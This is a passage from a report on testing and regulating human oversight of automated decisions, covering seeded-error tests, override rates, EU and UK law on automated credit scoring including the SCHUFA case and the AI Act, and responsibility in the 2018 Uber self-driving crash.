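p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Employees who correct all 60 test errors may still miss up to about 5 per cent of such errors. If 2,000 real files a year contain one, the missed errors could affect nearly 100 people. To lower the upper bound to 1 per cent, the employees would have to correct all of 299 errors. If they missed three of the 60, the bound would rise to about 12 per cent.

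This calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. The 60 errors might be six faults in ten versions each, and an employee who recognises one version may recognise all ten. In the extreme case, the test provides no more information than a test with six errors, and the upper bound after a perfect result is 39 per cent.

A seeded-error test can also miss rare harms, because testers can plant only the faults they think of. The EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when errors are rare, so if every tenth file in a test week contains a fault, employees will probably look harder than they do in an ordinary week. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes a related criticism, that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures.

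The bank can reduce this problem by telling employees that it plants errors but not when, and by planting them rarely. If ten employees each handled ten files a day, and one in every 200 files contained a planted error, collecting 60 results would take 120 working days. The bank could also compare how many documents employees open during tests with how many they open at other times.

Reviewers' answers about whether they feel in control are poor evidence of real influence, though asking them is much quicker than testing it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

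### Useful and harmful overrides

Some organisations count how often reviewers overrule the system. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS points out that this may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about whether the officers were judging for themselves.

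A high override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose two bank employees each review 1,000 files, and the system is wrong about 100 of them:

| | Employee A | Employee B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Useful (wrong result made right) | 80 | 10 |
| Harmful (right result made wrong) | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 180 |

Reviewers A and B both override 10 per cent of the system's decisions, but A removes more than half of the wrong decisions, while B nearly doubles them. To tell the reviewers apart, the bank has to calculate what share of the system's errors each one corrects and what share of its right results each one makes wrong. A corrects 80 per cent of the errors and makes about 2 per cent of the right results wrong. For B, both rates are 10 per cent.

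The bank should also separate wrongful refusals from bad loans, since wrongful refusals harm applicants, while the bank bears much of the loss from bad loans. Even A's figures would be worrying if all 20 harmful overrides were refusals of migrant workers.

In an involved interaction, there may be no machine result to override, because the system produces none until the employee has answered. The bank can create one by replaying each case with the standard answers the system would use if nobody replied. It can then compare this result with the actual decision and count the useful and harmful changes, though the count depends on which standard answers the bank chooses.

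Finding out which decisions were right is harder. With planted errors, the bank knows the right answer in advance. For real cases, it could have someone who hasn't seen the original decision check the facts in a sample. The sample would include cases that nobody changed, because checking only overrides would miss the errors that employees let through.

The EDPS checklist suggests error detection rate and override frequency as indicators, and recommends that organisations record and analyse every override. Like Herrmann, it warns against using a system that needs frequent intervention, so a high override rate may indicate both attentive reviewers and a bad system.

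### Checklists and empirical tests

Most organisations would find it easier to fill in a form than to run these tests. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with empirical tests for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act. With a checklist, an auditor might confirm that the reviewer has been made aware of automation bias, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. Checklists are cheap, and auditors already use them in other fields. But all three items could be true of an employee who approves every score of 50 or more. The list of possible items is also endless, and it is unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check.

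In an empirical test, reviewers oversee the system for a set period while researchers measure whether the reviewers detect faulty outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, for example two ways of explaining a score. Such tests produce evidence that oversight works, but running them requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not apply to another workplace, and an organisation may have to repeat the test when it updates the system or changes its staff.

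Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, using a test where a checklist gives no clear result. Neither method solves the problem that a system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so testers may have no agreed right answer to compare with. Without concrete standards, small companies can't tell whether they comply, and almost any arrangement can be defended afterwards as the best possible one.

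Replay tests could fill part of the gap. They need no participants, and a bank could run them on hundreds of logged cases after every update. Seeded errors take up employees' time, so the bank could then reserve them for the questions with the most influence in the replays. The EDPS checklist already mixes the two approaches, since some of its items cover whether the organisation tests its reviewers, including on how they decide without the system. The EDPS offers the checklist for self-assessment and says it is not a formal compliance tool.

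### Three layers of oversight

The employee can't run most of these tests on himself. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers, which at the bank might look like this:

| Layer | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The employee | The facts and questions in one application | Correct or stop that application |
| Systemic | An analyst or developer | Results by group, replays and planted errors | Change the questions, the rules or the model |
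| Compliance | A compliance officer | Reports from the other two, complaints and legal duties | Order changes or suspend the system |

Their documentation template has three parts. The first describes the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The second describes the goals and tools of the oversight, the people responsible for it, their authority and how they report problems. The third describes how these people monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. An organisation fills in the second and third parts for each layer that applies to it.

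One of their examples is a system that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, with more of them if English is not the applicant's first language, and these errors can lower the score. A hiring manager sees a warning about sound quality and transcription errors, and can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups. A compliance officer decides whether a reported problem is a fairness issue, and can stop the scoring.

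Filling in the template for this case showed that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues also tried the template on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They completed all four examples themselves, so the examples show that the template can expose gaps on paper, but not that it leads to better decisions. The template has a place for measurable outcomes, such as reduced error rates, where the bank could enter its test results.

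### The European standard

Organisations have been waiting for a technical standard that turns the AI Act's general duties into specific requirements. In February 2026, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) described EN 18229-1 as a single standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards bodies have since split it, and Part 1 now covers only logging. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft that went out for comment in May, carries a warning that it is not yet a European Standard.

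Part 3 now covers human oversight. Its draft appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to the German standards body DIN's page on it, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft has clauses on testing for automation bias, reviewing decisions afterwards, how quickly a person must be able to react, and functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. None of its headings concerns replaying cases or measuring how much a reviewer's answers change.

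Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) explains that a separate international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the technical side of logging, and that Part 1 of EN 18229 connects it to the AI Act. When the EU cites a finished standard in its Official Journal, organisations that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard for the AI Act to reach this stage, in October 2026. Neither part of EN 18229 has been cited yet, so for now organisations have to decide for themselves what to test and record.

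### What the system has to record

AESIA recommends recording both the action that the system proposed and the one that the person finally took. That is enough to count overrides, but not to replay a case. For air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues also want the intermediate steps, such as the wind estimates behind a predicted flight path, in logs that nobody can alter afterwards. For the tests described here, the bank would need to record:

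- the applicant's data as they stood at the time, and any replies from outside services such as a credit agency
- the versions of the model, rules and thresholds, and any random settings
- each question in its exact wording, with the possible answers and whatever else was on the screen
- each answer, who gave it and when, and which documents they had opened
- questions that nobody answered, and the standard answers that the system used instead
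- corrections and stops that the employee made without being asked
- the intermediate values before and after each answer, such as income and score
- any result that the system proposed, the final decision, and when each action took effect
- later complaints, appeals and corrections.

If the agent emailed the farm before it asked the employee, the inspector can tell from the recorded times, without a replay, that the employee's answer came too late. The bank should keep the list of planted errors separate from these records, where the employees can't see it. The records may later help establish who was at fault for a wrong decision.

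Such a detailed log creates risks. It holds copies of applicants' bank statements, so the bank needs to limit who can read it and how long it is kept. It also shows how long each employee spends on every question, and a manager who used those times to make employees work faster would make the review worse.

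## What EU and UK law require of the human reviewer

EU and UK law place duties mainly on organisations, and almost none on the bank employee who reviews the system's output. Under data protection law, the duties fall mainly on the controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are used. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both provider and deployer, and it is also the controller of the applicant's data.

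Data protection law has special rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, whether or not they take part in each decision.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) treated this right as a general prohibition, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

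The prohibition has three exceptions. A controller may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same safeguards, along with measures against errors and discrimination. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

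A human can enter the process before or after the decision. If a reviewer takes a meaningful part before the decision, Article 22 does not apply. If nobody does, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene afterwards. The GDPR does not specify how either kind of review should work.

In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities ask that human review be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Under trivial monitoring, the bank employee could not overturn the refusal of the seasonal worker's loan, so the refusal would probably count as solely automated. Under endpoint action, he could overturn it, but he would meet the guidelines only if he looked beyond the score of 38.

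### Who scored and who decided in the SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans and sends the scores to banks and other customers. A lender turned down a woman whom the court calls OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

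Hesse's data protection commissioner refused to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU held that SCHUFA took a decision within the meaning of Article 22 of the GDPR when it calculated an applicant's credit score, even though the lender had the last word. The court considered the term "decision" broad enough to include a calculated probability, and SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. The effect on applicants was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

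The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision. The lender could not explain it either, because it generally does not know how the score was calculated.

The judgment left it to the court in Wiesbaden to determine whether section 31 of the German data protection act, which regulates the use of credit scores, authorises automated decisions of this kind. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, partly because section 31 covers using a score but not calculating one. If section 31 was a valid basis, the court still had to check whether the GDPR's other conditions were met. If it wasn't, SCHUFA had been violating the prohibition.

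The CJEU set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. A lender that refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores would resemble the banks in the case. If its employees read the applicants' files and then lent to 300 of every 1,000, it would be much less clear whether the lender was drawing "strongly" on the score.

German courts have since required case-by-case assessment. In February 2025, Munich's higher regional court (OLG München) considered a claim against scoring in general in the order *Kein Anspruch auf Erstellung eines automatisierten Scorewertes* (2025). It took the view that calculating a score is an internal step that does not harm anyone by itself, and that whether a decision depended on the score must be examined in each case. In September, the same court confirmed in *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung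 durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025) that a claimant who wants to stop the scoring must prove the facts of the individual case.

This is a heavy burden for an applicant, who cannot see how the lender used her score. A record of how often the lender's employees depart from the score would be good evidence, but only the lender has it. The Austrian man refused by an energy company had an easier case because the company had rejected him automatically. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the Austrian authority prohibited KSV1870 from calculating and passing on his scores for automated decisions unless he consents.

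### What the controller has to explain

For automated decisions, the GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the CJEU decided the dispute over a phone contract worth 10 euros a month, which concerned what this right means in practice. An Austrian court had already issued a final ruling that the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not given the customer enough information, but the court that had to enforce the ruling did not know what to order the agency to do.

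The CJEU answered that the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. Datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the judgment as requiring the explanation to be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible". Handing over a complex formula or an algorithm does not meet this standard, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. If the controller believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

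The CJEU suggested that a controller could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The replay test produces such statements. The bank could write to the seasonal worker, "If we had averaged your income over twelve months, known about your winter contract and ignored your job changes, you would have scored 57 instead of 38." She could then send the bank that contract.

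German courts have gone into more detail. In *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), the Bayreuth regional court ordered a credit agency to explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight, and held that trade secrecy did not prevent this. In November 2025, the Wiesbaden administrative court ruled that SCHUFA had to give a detailed, individual explanation to a consumer who had a score of 85.96 per cent and did not get a loan. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the decision requires the data protection authority to enforce this duty.

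### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk and lists many of them in its Annex III. They include assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and determining who is eligible for essential public benefits. Four articles matter most for a reviewer and the person whose case he handles:

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement | Date for uses listed in Annex III |
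|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to suitable people and monitor the system | 2 December 2027 |
| 27 | Some deployers | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026, with some doubt |

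Under Article 14, the provider must enable the reviewer to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. The reviewer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. The extent of these requirements depends on the risks and the context. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

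Article 26 requires the deployer to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. A trained employee with forty open files and a manager who discourages overrides has little support or authority.

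Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. Before they first use an AI system, they have to describe which groups it will affect, what harm it could do them, how human oversight will work, and what will happen if the harm occurs. The bank would have to do this, but the article doesn't require it to turn the risks it finds into questions for its employees.

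Article 86 entitles a person to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The text, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so a reviewer's involvement does not remove the right. A version of the SCHUFA problem could still arise if a credit agency runs the system and a bank receives only the score. It is unclear whether the bank is then a deployer, and the agency may reply that it took no decision.

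The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the AI Act for concentrating on providers when the design and context of the work also cause automation bias. A provider can put a warning about automation bias on the screen, but the bank sets the targets and decides how many files an employee gets each day.

The division of labour between provider and deployer also fits involved interaction rather badly, because the provider writes the questions but the deployer's staff know about the resort. If the bank adds its own questions to a system it has bought, this could count as a substantial modification, which would make the bank the system's new provider, with all of a provider's duties.

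### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses in Annex III, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment and credit assessment among those uses. As of December 2026, banks do not yet have to comply with Articles 14, 26 or 27.

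The wording of Articles 14, 26 and 86 did not change. Under the amended Article 27, a deployer may refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating it. If a deployer becomes a provider by modifying a system, the original provider must now give it technical documentation, a description of known failures, and access for testing. This would make it easier for the bank to add its own questions.

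Article 86 was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, if a refused applicant relies on Article 86, the bank can answer that its system is not yet high-risk in law.

Some changes already affect reviewers. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union also now allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. This gives a bank a clearer legal basis for counting its refusals by ethnic group, but the new provision does not require it to do so.

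If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the AI Act's rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The bank could therefore keep its present scoring model for years without meeting Article 14, as long as it leaves the design alone. Rebuilding the model to prompt the employee for information about gaps in income might count as a significant change and make all the rules apply. That would give the bank a reason not to make an improvement that Article 14 is meant to encourage.

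SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the European Commission proposed a further omnibus on data and cybersecurity rules at the same time. Under the Commission's proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even if a human could have taken the same decision, which would make it easier to leave the reviewer out altogether.

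### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means evaluating a person by automated means. The government can make regulations that define which kinds of involvement are meaningful.

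The larger change is that the UK now generally permits significant automated decisions, whereas the EU prohibits them with exceptions. Tight restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data. In other cases, the controller must tell people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British bank could use a computer to refuse the seasonal worker without her consent, and she could then ask for a person to look at the refusal.

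These safeguards apply to decisions the controller has already taken. If an authority automatically stopped a family's child benefit, the family could demand a human review, but Article 22C would not require the authority to keep paying in the meantime. HMRC's promise to give claimants at least a month before it suspends payments is more useful to a family that booked a flight but never boarded it.

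Chiodo and colleagues cite guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, that dates from before the new articles took effect. Under this guidance, a decision is not solely automated if a person weighs up and interprets the machine's result before applying it to someone. The ICO also warned in its guidance on the old Article 22 that a process may still be solely automated if a person only enters the data. The new wording is compatible with both points, since typing in a date of birth is human involvement but would hardly count as meaningful involvement in the decision.

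The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but the Act covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is established (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A British company that sells a scoring system to a bank in Finland will have to design it for human oversight, though it could sell a different version in the UK.

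### The legal case for involved interaction

Chiodo and colleagues argue that the law in effect requires a human to act at the end of the process. Article 22 restricts decisions in which a person can only approve the result, and under the ICO's guidance the restriction no longer applies once someone weighs the result at the end. They read the AI Act's requirement of "effective" oversight the same way. Neither law describes a reviewer who contributes earlier. Chiodo and colleagues quote another legal scholar's observation that substantial human intervention at previous stages "appears to be irrelevant".

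Chiodo and colleagues then argue that one choice at the end is not enough to achieve the laws' aims. Human oversight under Article 14 should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Article 22 requires measures to safeguard the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. An employee who sees only a score cannot tell whether it violates any of these, whereas questions show him some of the factors the system is using. They therefore want regulators to name the three setups in their guidance, require at least an endpoint action and recommend involved interaction.

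The law accepts an endpoint action but does not require one. Article 14 lists understanding and monitoring as well as overriding, and a provider can comply with a system that asks questions throughout. More explicit guidance would still help, because a developer reading the current rules could easily conclude that an override button is enough.

Chiodo and colleagues also assign the safeguarding duties to the human reviewer, but the GDPR puts them on the controller, and the AI Act divides them between provider and deployer. This weakens the argument somewhat, because an organisation can protect rights in ways other than informing the reviewer better. The bank can remove mother tongue from the model, compare refusals between groups, or let applicants correct their income figures. Involved interaction is one way to meet the duties, and it has an advantage mainly where the missing information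 differs from case to case.

### Would it have kept SCHUFA outside Article 22?

Chiodo and colleagues argue that SCHUFA violated Article 22 because the banks went from taking an endpoint action to trivial monitoring. They also argue that real queries during the calculation would have prevented this.

The judgment does not support all of this. The CJEU found no violation and left that question to the Wiesbaden court. It also did not rule on whether a bank employee who approves every score above a threshold is meaningfully involved. It considered SCHUFA's automated calculation and how much the lender's action depended on it, and said little about the reviewer at the bank.

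Part of the argument still holds, though, because calculating the scores might not have counted as a decision if lenders had given them less weight. A lender could give the SCHUFA score less weight by making it one of several inputs to its own involved interaction. Suppose a poor score lowers an applicant's total by 10 points, and an employee's answers about the applicant's work and income can change it by 30. The score would then determine the outcome in far fewer cases.

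What Chiodo and colleagues propose is different, because in their version SCHUFA's system would ask the bank questions while it calculates. This would be hard to arrange between two companies:

- The bank would have to send SCHUFA details of the applicant's jobs and contracts, although the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose.
- The companies might become joint controllers and would have to agree who answers to the applicant.
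- Each question would reveal something about a method that SCHUFA wanted to keep secret.
- The same person could get different scores at different banks, depending on who answered.

If SCHUFA stored the answers to avoid the last problem, one employee's mistaken answer of "a lost job" would affect the seasonal worker's applications to every other lender. SCHUFA could ask its own staff instead, but they would have no more information about the resort than SCHUFA's computer has. Involved interaction is much easier to defend in law and in practice when the organisation that decides also runs the system.

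### Answers by rote and answers without a decision

Real queries do not guarantee meaningful involvement. Chiodo and colleagues admit that an algorithm might be able to answer them all, but expect that SCHUFA would have had an incentive to avoid this because it wanted to stay outside Article 22. A company with that incentive could also write questions that look demanding and train its staff to answer them in two seconds. An authority applying the 2018 guidelines would have to find out whether the reviewer considered the data, which it could not do by counting the reviewer's answers.

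Careful answers may also not be enough. In the loan example, the employee interprets the applicant's circumstances, which takes more judgement than entering data, but he never considers whether the bank should lend to her. A strict authority could say that he only supplied input to a decision the system took.

To be safe, a bank could show the reviewer the result after his last answer and let him change it before it takes effect. This adds an endpoint choice to the involved interaction and fits the existing guidelines better than only asking him questions.

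### Losing safeguards when a human takes part

Suppose two banks in the EU refuse the seasonal worker. The first decides entirely by computer, relying on her consent. Under Article 22, she can demand a human review, put her case and contest the refusal, and she is entitled to an explanation of the logic. At the second, an employee takes part in an involved interaction, reads her file too quickly and wrongly answers "a lost job". If his involvement counts as meaningful, Article 22 does not apply and she has none of these rights under it, so she has less protection against his mistake than against one made by the computer.

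The CJEU's SCHUFA judgment reduced this problem for credit scores, because an agency can fall under Article 22 even though a lender comes between it and the applicant. The problem remains for a bank that does its own scoring. The applicant keeps her general rights to see her data and have errors corrected, and the bank must still obey equality law. But "a lost job" is an employee's interpretation, and the bank may dispute that it is an error in her data.

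The EU has a better solution for credit. Under the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can request human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess her creditworthiness, even if the assessment is only partly automated. She can obtain an explanation, give her view and ask the lender to review its decision. The seasonal worker would have these rights at both banks. Article 86 of the AI Act is similar but offers only an explanation.

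UK law has the same weakness as Article 22, since Article 22C protects people only against decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Organisations in the EU and the UK can offer everyone a review, even when the law doesn't require one. Any authority that recommends involved interaction should also recommend offering this review, or its advice will encourage organisations to adopt a design that takes rights away from applicants.

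### Regulating the whole system

Other scholars doubt that the law should try to improve decisions by requiring more human involvement. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticise the assumption that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. The combination can just as well have the weaknesses of both, or new weaknesses that arise when one hands over to the other. They want lawmakers to regulate the human and the machine as one system, and point to railways, nuclear power and medical devices, where regulators have long dealt with operators as well as equipment.

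They also ask lawmakers to state the reviewer's purpose. A reviewer might correct errors, keep the process going when the machine fails, give the applicant someone to talk to, slow a decision down, or take responsibility for it. These jobs need different designs. The employee who knows about the resort is well placed to correct an income figure, but if the purpose is to treat the applicant with respect, the applicant may gain more from talking with the employee than from the answers the employee gives a computer.

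Ben Green's criticism of symbolic oversight supports the same conclusion. A rule requiring three real queries would be harder to satisfy than one requiring only a reviewer, but an organisation could still treat it as a formality. If the law instead required the bank to show that it rarely refuses creditworthy seasonal workers, the bank could either ask its employees or use twelve months of income for everyone.

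Such a rule would still need a reviewer. A bank could treat seasonal workers fairly as a group and still be wrong about this one, and someone has to be able to find her contract and change the result. Involved interaction is also compatible with regulating the whole system, since Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn against simply adding a human to an existing process. But lawmakers would have to prescribe the result and leave the number of questions to the organisation. The organisation would then have to prove, with replays and planted errors, that its reviewers make a difference. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to this with the word "effectively", though the Act does not set an error rate or require such a test.

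## Responsibility when human and machine both shaped the decision

Even a well-tested system will sometimes wrongly refuse someone. If the employee's answers and the system's calculations both contributed to the refusal, it can be hard to say who should be held responsible.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. People normally hold a maker or operator responsible because that person could foresee and control what the machine did, but a machine that learns can behave in ways nobody foresaw. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022) quotes Matthias's view that blaming people for machines they could not sufficiently control would be unjust, but if nobody is to blame, the person harmed has nobody to turn to.

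People may also fill the gap by blaming the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how someone with limited control over an automated system can get the blame for what it does. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, as EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains. The bank, for example, could reprimand an employee for refusing the seasonal worker even though his screen never showed her contract.

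### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was alone in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes her task in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). She had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to log unusual events on a tablet. If she steered, braked or accelerated, the self-driving system disengaged.

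| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | It switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path |
| 1.5 | It detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It recognises an emergency, but suppresses braking for one second and gives no alert |
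| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, with the car at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had introduced the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision.

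The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Vasquez had looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on a different phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Chiodo and colleagues list fatigue among the failures in this case, but the investigators found no evidence of it.

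Uber had removed several protections before the crash. About five months earlier, it had stopped sending a second operator in each car. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking in self-driving mode, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system on, the car avoided a collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. Supervisors rarely reviewed videos of the operators, although the videos they did review over less than a year showed 18 operators breaking the phone policy. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed cameras that trigger an alert when an operator looks away for several seconds.

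The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The board does not assign legal liability.

In March 2019 a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*) and returned the case to colleagues in the Phoenix area to decide whether to file charges (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Vasquez later faced a charge of negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

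Chiodo and colleagues write that both criminal and civil liability fell on Vasquez. However, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. A settlement is not a finding of liability, but it means Uber did not leave its employee to deal with the family's claim.

The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez could probably have prevented the death, and watching the road was her main duty. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only". But the NTSB points out that people are very poor at this job and become less attentive as a system becomes more reliable. Uber gave the task to one person, on a route she had already completed 73 times in self-driving mode, and rarely checked how operators were doing it.

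### Whether this was trivial monitoring

Chiodo and colleagues classify the car as trivial monitoring because the operator could take over but could not otherwise change the system's decisions. This classification is right if the output is whatever the self-driving system computes, because touching the brake or the wheel ended that computation, much like the emergency stop in the oracle model.

If the output is the car's path, the label doesn't fit, because Vasquez could brake or swerve, and either would have taken the car somewhere different. She could also take over the driving entirely, unlike a bank employee who can only block a refusal.

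She could also return control to the system. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later and re-engaged the system ten seconds after that. It then continued from wherever she had left the car, so a whole trip could look a little like an involved interaction.

Baum and Laux's test describes the safety driver's role more clearly than the label "trivial monitoring" does. The car kept going if she did nothing, so she was on the loop. "Trivial monitoring" suggests that she could do very little, which would make it unfair to punish her. But she had a great deal of power and little help in knowing when to use it, since the system tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds before it alerted the driver.

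### Easier to explain, harder to attribute

Chiodo and colleagues argue that the human's contribution is fairly easy to identify in trivial monitoring and endpoint action. Somebody decides to use the system, and somebody decides at the end whether and how to use its output.

An involved interaction is easier to explain, because the questions and answers show which factors went into the result. But each answer changes what the system does next, and each question can change how the reviewer sees the case and answers later questions. After a long exchange, it may be impossible to tell which step caused any harm, even with a complete log. The paper calls this trade-off between explainability and responsibility "unavoidable".

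Suppose the employee correctly tells the bank's system that the seasonal worker's two months without wages were a gap between seasons. He then wrongly says that she has no work this winter and that her job changes should count against her. She scores 36 instead of 57, and the bank refuses the loan.

The bank can use the log to tell her which two answers led to the refusal. It could not do this if the employee had simply declined her application because of a score of 38. But the log does not show who was at fault. The employee may have been careless, or the system may have shown him only the first page of her file when the contract was on the second. The question about job changes may have been confusing, or his manager may have told him to be strict with seasonal workers.

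### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

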